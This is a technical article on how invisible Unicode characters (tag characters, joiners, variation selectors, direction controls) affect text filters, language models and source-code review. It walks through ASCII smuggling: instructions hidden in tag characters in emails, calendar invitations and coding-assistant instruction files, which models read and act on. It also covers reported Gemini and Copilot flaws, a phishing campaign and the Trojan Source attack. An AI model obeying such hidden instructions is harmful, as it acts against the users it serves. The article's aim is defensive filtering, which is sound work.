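| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Marks a word boundary or possible line break in languages without visible word spacing, such as Thai and Khmer | The boundary disappears |
| Word joiner (U+2060) | Prevents a line break | A line may break in an awkward place |
| Soft hyphen (U+00AD) | Marks where a long word may be hyphenated | Usually none |
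| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) | Keeps neighboring letters from connecting | One Persian word can become another |
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Connects neighboring letters or emojis | Sinhala words can look wrong, and one emoji can become two |
| Variation selectors | Choose a form of the preceding character | A colored emoji can become a plain symbol |
| Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) | Spell the region code in a few flag emojis | The flag turns black |

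The Welsh flag emoji consists of seven code points, six of them tag characters. Five of these spell "gbwls", the region code for Wales, and the sixth, the cancel tag, ends the sequence.

| U+1F3F4 | U+E0067 | U+E0062 | U+E0077 | U+E006C | U+E0073 | U+E007F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flag | Tag g | Tag b | Tag w | Tag l | Tag s | Cancel tag |

The flags of England and Scotland are each encoded as a black flag followed by six invisible tag characters. If a cleaning step deletes the tag characters, only the black flag remains, so a rugby score that uses flags in place of team names no longer shows which team is which.

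Variation selectors can preserve distinctions that normalization would otherwise erase. Some Chinese characters have a variant form with its own code point, which all four normalization forms replace with the code point of the ordinary character. The Unicode Consortium therefore defines 1,002 sequences in which a variation selector after the ordinary character specifies the variant. Normalization doesn't change these sequences, but deleting the selectors erases the distinction.

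Unicode's general categories are a poor guide to what a program should delete. Removing everything in the "format character" category also deletes the visible Arabic year sign, and it misses the variation selectors, which Unicode classes as combining marks. The default-ignorable property, which the skeleton procedure uses, is a better starting point, although it covers every character in the table above.

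The same routine would damage text that contains annotation characters, which separate a sentence from notes on its words. Deleting only these characters runs the notes into the sentence, and the consortium warns that the result can be unreadable or have the opposite meaning. It advises programs that receive plain text to either keep the characters or delete both the characters and the notes.

Some invisible characters get into a message by accident. U+FEFF at the start of a file indicates its byte order, and software should discard it when reading UTF-8. If a program joins two files without removing the second file's U+FEFF, that character ends up in the middle of the text. A filter that treats every invisible character as suspicious would flag the resulting text.

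### How a model receives text that nobody saw

When a font can't draw a visible character, it normally shows a substitute such as an empty box. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* makes an exception for whitespace and default-ignorable characters, which should leave no mark. This spares people with older software from seeing boxes in the middle of ordinary words, but it also hides these characters when they don't belong in the text.

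The model has no such exception, because most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared keep zero-width characters, and byte-level tokenizers can represent any code point.

Tag characters pose an extra risk because they mirror the printable ASCII characters one for one, so a series of them can spell a whole sentence. The Unicode Consortium says they can express "only tag values and never textual content itself", but that rule governs how people should use the characters and doesn't constrain language models. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that models trained on large amounts of text can read such hidden characters and act on them. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling. In AWS's example, an assistant summarizes an email and also obeys an instruction in it that the recipient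 can't see.

### Where joiners belong

The two joiners are the hardest characters to judge because people need them to write everyday words. In a Persian example from the Unicode security standard, the letters noon, alef, meem, heh, alef and yeh mean "names of". Adding a zero-width non-joiner between the heh and the second alef changes the meaning to "a letter" (as in mail).

The Unicode Consortium removed both joiners from the standard's recommended profile for identifiers in version 15.0. It still describes three contexts in which software should allow them, and developers who allow them anywhere else must document it.

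Two of the contexts involve a sign called a virama. In many South Asian scripts, a consonant letter includes a vowel, which the virama removes. The consonant can then fuse with the next one into a combined shape.

| Character | Where the standard allows it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-joiner | Between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Arabic script | Persian "a letter" |
| Non-joiner | After a letter with a virama and before another letter | The Malayalam word for "eyewitness", which is incorrect without it |
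| Joiner | After a letter with a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign comes next | "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala |

In Sinhala, deleting the space in "Sri Lanka" leaves the name legible, but deleting the zero-width joiner separates the letters of "Sri", which the Unicode Consortium calls unacceptable. A cleaning step that preserves spaces and deletes every zero-width character therefore removes the character that matters more in Sinhala.

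A non-joiner inside the English word "menu" fits none of the three contexts, because Latin letters don't normally connect. A filter can therefore keep the joiners in Persian and Sinhala while removing stray ones from English.

But the consortium wrote these rules for names, and messages contain other legitimate joiners. The emoji for a female cook is a woman, a joiner and a frying pan. Neither picture is a letter, so a filter that applied the rules strictly would remove the joiner and leave two separate emoji. It would also remove joiners from teaching material. An Arabic textbook can put them around a single letter to show the shape it takes in the middle of a word, and a homework assistant should be able to discuss that shape.

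If someone accidentally presses the non-joiner key twice in the Persian word for "a letter", neither copy stands directly between two letters, so neither satisfies the rule. A program that deletes both turns the word into "names of". The program can avoid this error by reducing the pair to one before checking the context.

The standard suggests that software that can go further should judge joiners by their appearance. A developer may disallow a joiner that makes no visible difference in common fonts, and may allow one outside the three contexts if it changes how the text looks. This is closer to what a person would want, but it requires data about each script.

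The filter can delete joiners from its search copy. Search programs and spell-checkers ordinarily ignore them, as the Unicode Consortium recommends, though it warns about scripts in which joiners affect spelling. Deleting them lets a word list match "menu" despite a stray non-joiner. It also makes the two Persian words identical, so a filter that lists one will flag the other unless it checks the original text before acting. The model should receive the text with the joiner, because otherwise it may answer about names when the user asked about a letter.

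### Finding characters in the wrong place

Variation selectors and tag characters need similar rules. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes a definition of "misplaced" default-ignorable characters, in response to outside specifications that would use variation selectors to add invisible metadata to plain text. Its criteria include the following.

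| Character | Misplaced when |
|---|---|
| Variation selector | It doesn't directly follow a character that can take one |
| Tag character | It isn't part of a valid emoji tag sequence |
| Any default-ignorable character except a tag character | It repeats the character before it, in almost all cases |
| Combining grapheme joiner, which affects sorting and the order of accents | It isn't between letters or combining marks |
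| Unassigned or deprecated character | Always |

Under the proposal, software would display a misplaced character as a missing glyph instead of interpreting or ignoring it. Freytag and colleagues give prompt injection as one of their reasons.

The proposal was for Unicode 18.0. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* announced revised text on variation sequences and related changes to the security section. The new display rule would help people only in software that follows it, and the model would receive the characters either way.

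The criteria are also useful in a filter, because a program can check them without guessing what the sender intended. A filter that uses them lets through the flag of Wales but catches the same tag characters in the middle of a word. It also needs the joiner rules, because a single non-joiner inside "menu" isn't misplaced under this definition. Nor is a variation selector after an ordinary letter, even if Unicode has never assigned that combination a meaning.

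For a stricter test, the filter can compare each combination with the consortium's three lists of approved variation sequences. The lists grow, so a filter with old data may flag a sequence that a newer phone produces correctly. For this reason, Freytag and colleagues want software that encounters an unknown combination to display the base character and ignore the selector. Similarly, a filter can record the unknown sequence without blocking the message.

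### A phishing campaign that split its words

Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe a campaign that Microsoft discovered by accident. Their team at Microsoft had written a detection rule, or signature, to find email that hid instructions for AI assistants in tag characters.

The first version flagged any message containing a code point from the tag block. It kept flagging legitimate mail, and Microsoft found that all of those messages contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. After the team excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were still harmless and came from email security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers who were testing or forwarding tag characters.

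The mistake is understandable if a developer doesn't know that the block is in use again. The Unicode Consortium deprecated all 97 of its characters in version 5.1, then restored 96 of them in versions 8.0 and 9.0 and reused them for flags. Only the old language tag is still deprecated, although Microsoft's report calls the block "largely deprecated".

In February 2026, the number of matches jumped.

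| Date in 2026 | Messages that matched the signature |
|---|---|
| February 8 | About 21,000 |
| February 9 | More than 1.3 million |
| February 26 | 2.37 million, the peak |
| Late March | Roughly 80 percent fewer per weekday than in the first phase |
| After May 15 | A sharp drop, with some activity until mid-June |

February 8 was a Sunday, so some increase on Monday was to be expected, but not one of more than sixtyfold. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft dates the peak to February 11, at over 2.3 million messages, in a chart caption, but to February 26 in the text. The chart covers only about a week on each side of the jump, so February 11 is probably just the highest day it shows.

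The team examined a sample of the messages and found no hidden instructions. The messages offered business loans and lines of credit, and the senders had inserted an invisible tag character into words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but an exact search would miss it, and a classifier's tokenizer could break it into unfamiliar pieces.

About 96 percent of the matches came from one cluster of senders, whose domain names combined words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". They used hundreds of disposable domains and sent many messages on weekdays but almost none at weekends. The wider campaign started before its senders adopted tag characters and continued after they dropped them.

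Most of the mail went through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform. Microsoft shared its findings with the company before publication. ActiveCampaign replied that it had tested the technique on its content moderation, and that adding invisible characters to messages did not change the verdicts. It also said that it treated heavy use of the characters as suspicious in itself.

The equal verdicts cited in the reply show that the characters made no difference to the moderation system, but not that the verdicts were right. The platform had delivered over a million of these messages on some days. If moderation would have wrongly approved a loan advertisement in plain text, normalization would not have corrected the decision.

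Microsoft reports that its email protection flagged over 99 percent of the messages through layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters. These included sender and link reputation, authentication checks, and spam and phishing classifiers. TNW concludes that the evasion failed, which is fair for Microsoft's system as a whole.

It is much weaker evidence of how a text filter would perform on its own. Microsoft doesn't report how many messages its text classifiers caught alone, or how many they would have caught without the extra characters. A filter in front of a chatbot may have no sender reputation or web links to check. Even in Microsoft's system, missing just under 1 percent of messages on the peak day would have meant missing up to 23,700.

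One of Microsoft's layers can take a picture of a message and extract the visible text, which restores "funding" because the picture contains only what a person would see. A hidden instruction doesn't appear in the picture either, so this check would miss what the signature was built to find. A filter that protects a model therefore has to examine the code points.

### Removing characters without losing the evidence

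The first of Microsoft's two practical lessons is to normalize before matching, which here means deleting or converting invisible characters before a filter searches for words. This needs a separate step because no Unicode normalization form removes tag characters.

Deleting an invisible tag character from the middle of "funding" restores the word that the recipient saw. This makes deletion safer here than it was for broken bytes in a model's output, where deleting a visible U+FFFD can create a word that the user didn't see.

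The second lesson is to treat rare characters as a signal. This conflicts with the first lesson if the cleaning step runs before the filter and keeps no record, because the filter then receives an ordinary "funding" with no sign that someone had split it. Microsoft would not have discovered the campaign this way if an earlier program had silently deleted the tag characters.

The solution is to count the characters before deleting them. The cleaning step can pass on the cleaned text with a short record of how many characters of each group it found, which were misplaced and where they were. This record should be searchable, as Microsoft's own product shows. The report includes sample searches that customers can use to find the senders' domain names and delivery patterns in their mail, but customers can't search for tag characters because the table they search doesn't contain the body of the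 message.

It is harder to decide how much weight to give the signal. Microsoft calls tag characters outside flags a "high-confidence signal" because normal mail so rarely contains them. But before the campaign, most of the signature's matches were harmless, even after the team had excluded flags. During the campaign, about 96 percent came from the phishing senders. This shift happened within a day, and only because the mail had changed.

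Both descriptions can be true, because a rule can flag a tiny share of harmless messages and still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. When attacks are rare, an engineer who blocks on this signal alone would mainly block messages from security researchers and badly configured mail systems. Using the signal to trigger a closer check, and watching for sudden increases, builds on what the signature did well.

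The following defaults suit a general chatbot.

| Characters found | Filter's search copy | Model's copy | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiner in an allowed context or a valid emoji | Delete, but check the original before blocking | Keep | None needed |
| Joiner elsewhere | Delete | Delete, unless the service teaches writing systems | Count |
| Approved variation sequence | Delete the selector | Keep | None needed |
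| Other variation selectors | Delete | Delete | Count, and note several in a row |
| Tag characters in a valid flag | Keep | Keep | None needed |
| Tag characters elsewhere | Delete | Delete | Count, and check more closely |

If the application can't change the model's copy of the text, the filter needs a second copy that replaces each tag character with the ASCII character it mirrors, so that the filter can apply the same policy to the hidden text as to the rest.

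### What AWS recommends

AWS's guide focuses on tag characters. Its Java and Python sample code deletes every character in the Unicode tag block before the text reaches the model. As an alternative, AWS describes a setting in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, its filtering service, that blocks messages containing tag characters.

AWS acknowledges that its code turns some flags black, but says that this affects few flags and doesn't matter to most business-critical operations. That may be true for a payroll assistant, but the Welsh flag probably matters in an assistant for tourists visiting Wales. Microsoft's exception for the three flags avoids the problem and has little downside.

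The blocking option has the same weakness, but the effect is worse. Its definition covers any content with tag characters, including all three flags, so a single emoji could get a customer's whole message blocked. AWS tells developers to test their normal traffic for false alarms. The setting also treats the forbidden characters as a conversation topic, described by a written definition and five sample phrases. A program can check exactly whether a code point lies between U+E0000 and U+E007F, so there is little reason to use a topic filter for this.

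| Question | AWS's sample code | Microsoft's advice for email |
|---|---|---|
| Which characters does it remove? | Tag characters and stray halves of characters | Tag characters, zero-width characters and other invisible ones |
| What happens to the three flags? | They turn black | The detection rule exempts them |
| Does it use the characters as a signal? | No | Yes |
| Where does it apply? | Before the model | Before content filters and before AI assistants |

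AWS's code leaves zero-width characters and variation selectors in place, so anyone who copies it still has to handle them. Applying Microsoft's advice literally to the assistant's copy of the text will damage Persian and Sinhala. AWS presents cleaning as one defence among several, because the outcome also depends on how the model interprets what remains.

### How model providers have responded

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) cites an August 2024 news report that Microsoft had fixed an ASCII smuggling flaw in Copilot that allowed data theft. By September 2026, Microsoft was also selling protection against prompt injection in email, including instructions hidden in invisible characters.

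A researcher at the security company FireTail reported that Gemini could receive hidden instructions through emails and calendar invitations. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google dismissed this as social engineering, an attack that works by deceiving a person, and left responsibility with the user.

Users can't be careful about text they can't see, but the application can find tag characters with a simple range check, so it is in a much better position to act than the person reading the invitation. Google's position still has some merit, since deleting the characters wouldn't stop a model from obeying an instruction in ordinary text.

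BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were affected in FireTail's tests, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. Resistance could mean that the service deleted the characters or that the model received them and didn't act on them. The difference matters to an engineer who needs to know what the model reads, because a model that receives the characters could start acting on them after an update, without warning.

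These results date from October 2025 and are too old to show which products are safe now. In June 2026, OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, which TNW describes as a blunter response to the same class of attack. A protective mode in a chat product may not apply to applications that call the provider's model directly. Developers of these applications should clean text before sending it, whatever the provider does, and test again after each model update.

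Other software may already have removed the characters. Language Log reports that WordPress, which runs its site, apparently deletes tag characters from posts. An assistant tested only on WordPress pages could therefore appear to resist hidden text it never received.

### Getting the same result twice

A message can go through the same cleaning step more than once, for example at an email gateway and again inside an assistant. The second run should change nothing:

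clean(clean(x)) = clean(x)

An operation is idempotent if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. If cleaning software isn't idempotent, two components can run the same software and still end up with different text because one of them received a message that had already been cleaned.

NFC normalization is idempotent, and so is deleting a fixed list of characters, but a combination of the two may not be. Suppose "café" arrives with a zero-width space between the e and its separate accent, and the cleaning step applies NFC before deleting invisible characters. The zero-width space prevents NFC from combining the e and the accent, so the first pass leaves them as two characters, and a second pass would combine them into one.

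| Stage | End of the word |
|---|---|
| Original | e, zero-width space, accent |
| First run, after NFC | e, zero-width space, accent |
| First run, after deletion | e, accent |
| Second run, after NFC | é |

The zero-width space keeps NFC from combining the letter and accent. The step deletes the space only after applying NFC, so the first run produces the five-character "café" and the second produces the four-character version. A word list with the four-character version would match only after the second run. Deleting the zero-width space before applying NFC solves this case in a single run.

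The combining grapheme joiner causes a similar problem in Hebrew. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, this invisible character preserves the order of two vowel signs, patah and hiriq, that normalization would otherwise reverse. If a program normalizes the text and then deletes the joiner, the first run leaves the signs in their original order and the next run switches them. Deleting the joiner first makes the result stable but loses the distinction the writer wanted, so the model's copy of the text should keep the joiner.

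AWS found another cause in Java, which stores each code point above U+FFFF as two halves. If a message contains stray halves, deleting a tag character can join two of them into a new tag character, which a single pass leaves behind. AWS's Java code therefore also deletes stray halves and repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. Python stores characters differently, so the Python version needs only one pass.

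The published Java code shortens each code point to 16 bits before checking whether it is a stray half of a surrogate pair, so it mistakes some complete characters for halves. For example, it deletes U+2D800, a rare Chinese character that is visible and harmless. The Python version avoids this error by comparing the full code point. The simpler Java function that AWS warns against checks a range that ends too early, so it fails to remove the cancel tag.

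Running a cleaning step on its own output catches the first kind of mistake but not the other two, because a program that wrongly deletes a Chinese character does so every time. The test set should therefore include the first and last character of every range to be deleted, along with text that must stay unchanged, such as the Persian word for "a letter", "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala and the flag of Wales.

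## Checking text direction in source code

The rules for joiners, selectors and tag characters leave out one group of invisible characters, the direction controls. Deleting a direction control can move whole words to another place on the screen without changing their spelling. A person may therefore see a line in one order while a program reads it in another. This matters most in source code, because programmers approve code by looking at it, whereas a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) processes the characters in their stored order.

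### Why displayed order differs from stored order

Computers store Hebrew and Arabic in reading order, so the first letter of a Hebrew word comes first in memory and appears at the right end of the word on screen. A single line can contain text running in both directions, because numbers and English names run left to right even within Hebrew and Arabic. Without a shared rule, two programs could lay out the same price list differently. The Unicode Consortium (2026) provides that rule, the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm.

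The algorithm gives each character a level, which is even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text. A program then reverses stretches of characters, starting with the highest level and working down to level 1.

| Stage | Line |
|---|---|
| Stored | car is THE CAR in arabic |
| Levels | 0000000 1111111 0000000000 |
| Displayed | car is RAC EHT in arabic |

An Arabic reader starts at the right-hand end of the capitals and reads "THE CAR". A number inside Arabic text gets level 2, so the program reverses it twice and 25 still reads as 25.

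Letters have a fixed direction, but most punctuation takes its direction from the text around it and can appear in the wrong place. Suppose an English sentence quotes a Hebrew sign and is stored as "the sign WELCOME! is new", with capitals standing for Hebrew letters. Unicode's bidirectional algorithm displays it as "the sign EMOCLEW! is new", with the exclamation mark at the right end of the Hebrew word, where the word begins. An invisible right-to-left mark after the exclamation mark moves it to the left end. Unicode has twelve direction controls for such cases.

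| Kind | Code points | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | Act like an invisible letter with a fixed direction |
| Embeddings | U+202A, U+202B | Set a direction for the text that follows, and can disturb the text around it |
| Overrides | U+202D, U+202E | Force every following character into one direction, for example in a part number |
| Isolates | U+2066 to U+2068 | Set a direction without disturbing the surrounding text |
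| Closing characters | U+202C, U+2069 | End an embedding, override or isolate |

All these effects stop at the end of the paragraph. The Unicode Consortium recommends avoiding overrides where possible because of security concerns, and it says programs should ignore direction controls when comparing text.

### The Trojan Source disclosure

*Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, shows that direction controls can make a reviewer see a different program from the one the compiler processes. Most programming languages allow almost any character in a comment (a note that the compiler skips) or a string (text that the program handles as data). Direction controls placed there can change how the rest of the line appears, making a comment look like an instruction or the reverse. The paper demonstrates this in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust.

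*Trojan Source*, the research announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that open-source projects rely on people reading new code to catch malicious contributions. Like a filter that checks a converted copy of a message, a reviewer approves the displayed text, which can differ from the stored text that the compiler acts on.

Boucher and Anderson sent their first reports on July 25, 2021, and gave the recipients 99 days to prepare before publication on November 1. All nineteen companies and organizations they contacted acknowledged the report, and nine committed to a patch. Eleven offered rewards for reported flaws, and five of those paid an average of $2,246. Recipients tended to close a report at once if the problem didn't match a familiar kind of flaw. Naming specific products at risk was the best way to get action. CERT/CC, a US-sponsored center that coordinates disclosures, gave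 the suppliers a private place to discuss fixes.

The flaw was hard to attribute because the display algorithm and the compilers all worked as designed. MITRE, which assigns numbers in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, recorded it against the Unicode specification. According to the catalogue text in Debian's *CVE-2021-42574*, the specification already lets applications display program text without misleading reordering.

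Before publication, the researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used the technique. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, searched more than a billion commits (saved sets of changes) from January to mid-October 2021 for unclosed direction controls in comments and strings. It found 7,444, or fewer than one in 130,000. Of these, 98.8 percent were false alarms, such as controls at the start of file paths and badly formed strings in right-to-left languages. The rest included similar techniques, but not all were malicious. Some JavaScript authors had used direction controls to make their code harder to read.

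As with Microsoft's first searches for tag characters, a rule that blocked every match would mostly have blocked innocent work.

### How compilers, editors and code hosts responded

According to the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021), Rust 1.56.1 by default rejects any file whose comments or strings contain text-direction controls (embeddings, overrides, isolates or their closing characters). A programmer who needs one in a string can write an escape sequence, a visible code that stands for the character. The Rust team also searched every package version published on crates.io, the language's package site, and found the characters in only five packages, none of them malicious.

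GCC, a widely used compiler for C and other languages, takes a milder approach. GCC's *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters [CVE-2021-42574]* states that the problem "is not a compiler bug" but adds a warning with three settings. The default reports direction controls that lack a proper closing character, "any" reports every direction control, and "none" turns the warning off. GCC still compiles the program after a warning, so the warning protects only teams that read warnings or treat them as errors.

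LLVM, another compiler project, put its check in a separate tool to avoid slowing down the compiler. The Java team thought code editors should handle the problem.

These decisions reflect a disagreement about what compilers are for. Opponents of compiler checks argued that a compiler should just compile code, and that separate tools should look for suspicious patterns. Boucher and Anderson replied that compilers already warn about well-known dangers, such as an unsafe C function for reading input. Their argument is persuasive for compiled code, because all of it passes through a compiler, while reviewers may view it on many different displays. But compiler checks don't help with files that are never compiled, including the instruction files for AI coding tools.

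GitHub added a banner to files containing bidirectional text and announced it in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021). GitHub told programmers to ignore the banner if they had used the bidirectional characters intentionally and correctly. Other code hosts and editors made the characters visible.

| Tool | Protection |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Rejects nine of the twelve controls in comments and strings by default |
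| Cargo, Rust's package manager | Rejects direction controls in package description files by default |
| GCC | Warns about unclosed controls by default |
| LLVM | Offers a check in a separate tool |
| Dart | Flags controls in comments and strings |
| GitHub | Shows a banner and makes the controls visible |
| Bitbucket | Shows the controls as code points |
| GitLab, Visual Studio Code | Show the controls and possible look-alikes |
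| Emacs | Highlights uses that look suspicious |

The Rust protection is still in place, according to Rust's *TEXT_DIRECTION_CODEPOINT_IN_COMMENT*. *Add deny-by-default text_direction_codepoint lints* (Lo, 2026) extended it in May to the files that describe Rust packages. Lo made separate checks for comments and strings because some people have good reasons to put text-direction characters directly into strings. Dart's *text_direction_code_point_in_literal* advises programmers to escape or remove the characters. Boucher and Anderson recorded most of the editor and code-host changes by 2023, so a team that relies on one of these changes should test it in the current version.

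Old software also stays in use. Debian lists the Rust compiler in its "bullseye" release as still vulnerable, though later releases have the fix. The nine characters that Rust rejects don't include the three directional marks, which can also make a line of code misleading.

### Displaying code by its structure

The Unicode Consortium set up a group on source code in 2021. In *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS*, Honermann (2022) asked C++ developers to comment on the group's first draft, which became Unicode Technical Standard #55, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Consortium, 2024). The standard treats deception as one part of a wider problem, because ordinary Hebrew or Arabic text can also make a program unreadable.

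One example is a line that prints the word "coffee" followed by a price. Capitals again stand for Hebrew letters, and the line contains no direction controls.

| Version | Line |
|---|---|
| Stored | print("COFFEE", PRICE) |
| Displayed as plain text | print("ECIRP ,"EEFFOC) |
| Displayed by structure | print("EEFFOC", ECIRP) |

Only punctuation separates the two Hebrew words, so the algorithm treats them as one right-to-left stretch and reverses everything between the first letter and the last. The quotation marks then appear to enclose the wrong word. The consortium's examples also include a loop that seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet from alef to tav, but the stored order is tav to alef, so the loop does nothing. Banning direction controls wouldn't catch either mistake.

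The consortium's main remedy is for editors to divide each line into atoms, which are pieces whose order is part of the programming language, such as a name, a number or the contents of a string. The editor keeps the atoms in a fixed order and applies the bidirectional algorithm inside each one. Visual Studio Code has done this since version 1.66, except that it always starts comments from the left.

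Code also appears in emails, terminals and error messages, where the software displays it without information about its programming language. For these cases, the Unicode Consortium describes a conversion tool that removes unnecessary marks and inserts the ones needed for correct display. The tool is idempotent, so a project can run it on every contribution without accumulating changes. It works only if the programming language allows marks between atoms. Ada does, and Rust accepts left-to-right and right-to-left marks wherever it accepts a space.

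The standard also recommends that programming languages and editors recognize the same characters as line endings. Otherwise, the compiler may treat a line that looks like code in the editor as part of the comment above it.

The consortium and the Trojan Source researchers give conflicting advice on look-alike letters. Boucher and Anderson, in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, want editors and code hosts to make mixed-script look-alikes visible. The consortium advises against highlighting individual letters that resemble ASCII ones, because people who write in other scripts would see so many false alarms that they would turn the feature off. They also need the protection most, since they switch keyboards while typing and can easily leave a Latin O in a Russian name.

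The consortium instead recommends that tools compare the skeletons of names in the same program and check for mixed scripts within each part of a name. For example, "HTTPЗапрос" ("HTTP request") splits into a Latin part and a Cyrillic part, and neither is flagged because neither mixes scripts. This is the better default for multilingual projects, although a team that writes only in English may find simple highlighting enough.

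### A skeleton that takes direction into account

The basic skeleton replaces look-alike characters but keeps the stored order. Two strings with their characters in different orders can still look the same on screen if they contain right-to-left letters. The Unicode Consortium therefore defines a second function, bidiSkeleton(d, X), for a string X in a paragraph with direction d. The direction can be left to right, right to left, or that of the first character with a strong direction. The function has four steps:

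1. Put the characters in display order.
2. Move each combining mark back after its letter, since reversing the text puts the mark first.
3. Replace mirrored characters with their counterparts. In right-to-left text, for example, a stored ">" appears as "<".
4. Compute the basic skeleton.

Strings X and Y look alike in direction d if and only if bidiSkeleton(d, X) = bidiSkeleton(d, Y). The consortium's example uses two short strings containing the Hebrew letter shin with a dot. The table lists their characters by name because a browser would rearrange them.

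| Step | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Latin A, 1, <, shin, sin dot | Greek Alpha, shin, holam dot, >, 1 |
| 1. Display order | Latin A, 1, <, sin dot, shin | Greek Alpha, 1, >, holam dot, shin |
| 2. Marks after letters | Latin A, 1, <, shin, sin dot | Greek Alpha, 1, >, shin, holam dot |
| 3. Mirroring | No change | Greek Alpha, 1, <, shin, holam dot |
| 4. Basic skeleton | Latin A, l, <, shin, dot above | Latin A, l, <, shin, dot above |

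In the first string, the 1 follows a Latin letter and stays on the left. In the second, the 1 and the ">" follow a Hebrew letter, so they join its right-to-left text and appear to its left. Both strings have the same skeleton, even though their stored orders differ.

In a right-to-left paragraph, the strings look different. The 1 appears beside the A in the first and at the opposite end in the second. A tool that checks names in a program therefore has to account for the text direction the editor uses.

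The order of the steps matters because replacing look-alikes can change a character's direction, which would affect the reordering. Most text needs little extra processing. The Unicode Consortium allows software to go directly to the basic skeleton for a left-to-right paragraph without right-to-left letters.

In 2024, the consortium noted that the Rust compiler compared names without putting their characters in display order. It would therefore fail to flag two names that look identical in left-to-right text but contain a Latin a, a Hebrew alef and a 1 in different orders.

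### What each remedy costs

A ban on direction controls is easy to write and enforce, but almost all of the inconvenience falls on people who use right-to-left languages. In a string, they have to replace the control character with an escape sequence, so the program prints the text correctly but the source stays hard to read. In a comment, an escape sequence is useless because no program converts it. The Rust search suggests that few published packages would need changing, but it can't measure how many people avoid writing Hebrew or Arabic in their code because their tools display it so badly.

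Requiring writers to close each control within its comment or string still allows most legitimate uses. Boucher and Anderson prefer this to a complete ban because a closed control can't rearrange the code outside. The rule burdens people whose software inserts unclosed controls without their knowledge, and the researchers think these insertions explain most of the false alarms on GitHub. Text inside a comment or string can still appear in a misleading order, and the rule doesn't affect confusing lines that contain no controls.

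Making the characters visible lets everyone keep using them, but some ways of doing this make right-to-left text hard to read. The researchers found that vim, for example, shows direction controls as numbers instead of applying the bidirectional algorithm. The consortium gives an Arabic string that means "forbidden father" but looks like a badly drawn "welcome" if an editor forces its letters to run from left to right.

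The consortium recommends small markers that don't change what each character does. A reviewer who sees even small markers on every line of normal Hebrew will learn to ignore them, so editors should let people turn off the markers for common characters.

| Remedy | Cost to people who write right-to-left languages | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the controls | Escape sequences in strings, no fix for comments | Confusing lines without controls |
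| Require closing | Corrections to text from badly behaved tools | Misleading order inside a comment or string |
| Make them visible | Clutter, or broken text if the editor drops their effect | Anything the reviewer overlooks |
| Display by structure | None in software that supports it | Displays that don't know the language |

A project with Hebrew or Arabic contributors should display code according to its syntactic structure and require every direction control character to be closed. Banning these characters is reasonable in a project that has no right-to-left text, because any that appear there are probably a mistake or an attack.

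### Hidden characters in packages and instruction files

AI coding tools now read hidden characters too. Many projects include instruction files that set out the conventions a coding assistant should follow. The assistant acts on these files directly, without a compiler that could reject them.

GitHub's 2021 banner covered only bidirectional text. In May 2025, GitHub began to display a warning on files with hidden Unicode text, which it said could be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI" (GitHub, 2025). The announcement refers readers to Pillar Security's report on instruction files with hidden text and to an article about tag characters.

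The newer warning includes instructions for the reviewer to open the file in an editor that shows the characters and decide whether they are necessary. This is sensible for a person browsing the website, but an assistant that reads a downloaded copy doesn't receive the warning, so the project needs its own automatic check.

The warning also didn't solve a problem described the same month in *detecting malicious unicode* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), a post by the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Code review had missed some Unicode characters, and when a reader pointed out GitHub's new feature, the maintainer replied that it didn't help in this case. GitHub told the maintainer on the day of the post that it was treating the matter as a security issue and working on a fix.

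Invisible characters turned up in software projects again in March 2026. *Glassworm Is Back* (hn-hrcb.pages.dev, 2026) records a discussion of a report by the security company Aikido on a new wave of these attacks, linked to malware called GlassWorm. One participant compared two versions of a change to an affected project and concluded that someone had taken over the owner's account. If so, a warning for reviewers might have gone unseen, because an owner can often publish changes without review. Automatic checks before publication and installation would have had a better chance of catching the characters.

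Another participant wanted Unicode to remove all invisible characters. Persian spelling and Hebrew punctuation depend on some of them, and the removal wouldn't change the software and files that already contain them.

In October, Boychenko (2026) reported in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* two malicious Visual Studio Code themes, part of a GlassWorm-linked group with thousands of installations. This is evidence that the malware is still spreading through code-editor extensions, but not that it still relies on invisible characters.

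### What a language model reads

A language model that receives source code as text gets it in stored order, as a compiler does. The bidirectional algorithm reorders text only for display, so it does not affect the model's tokens. A model can therefore help review code whose display is misleading. It may still miss the direction controls, because they are only a few unfamiliar tokens among thousands. A model that works from a screenshot lacks this advantage because it gets the same reordered text as a human reviewer.

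A filter should search a prompt in stored order, because the model receives the text in that order. Before searching, the filter should count and delete the direction controls, as with other invisible characters. A direction-aware skeleton is useful for checking whether a person could confuse two names, but it is wrong for searching a prompt because it puts the text in display order.

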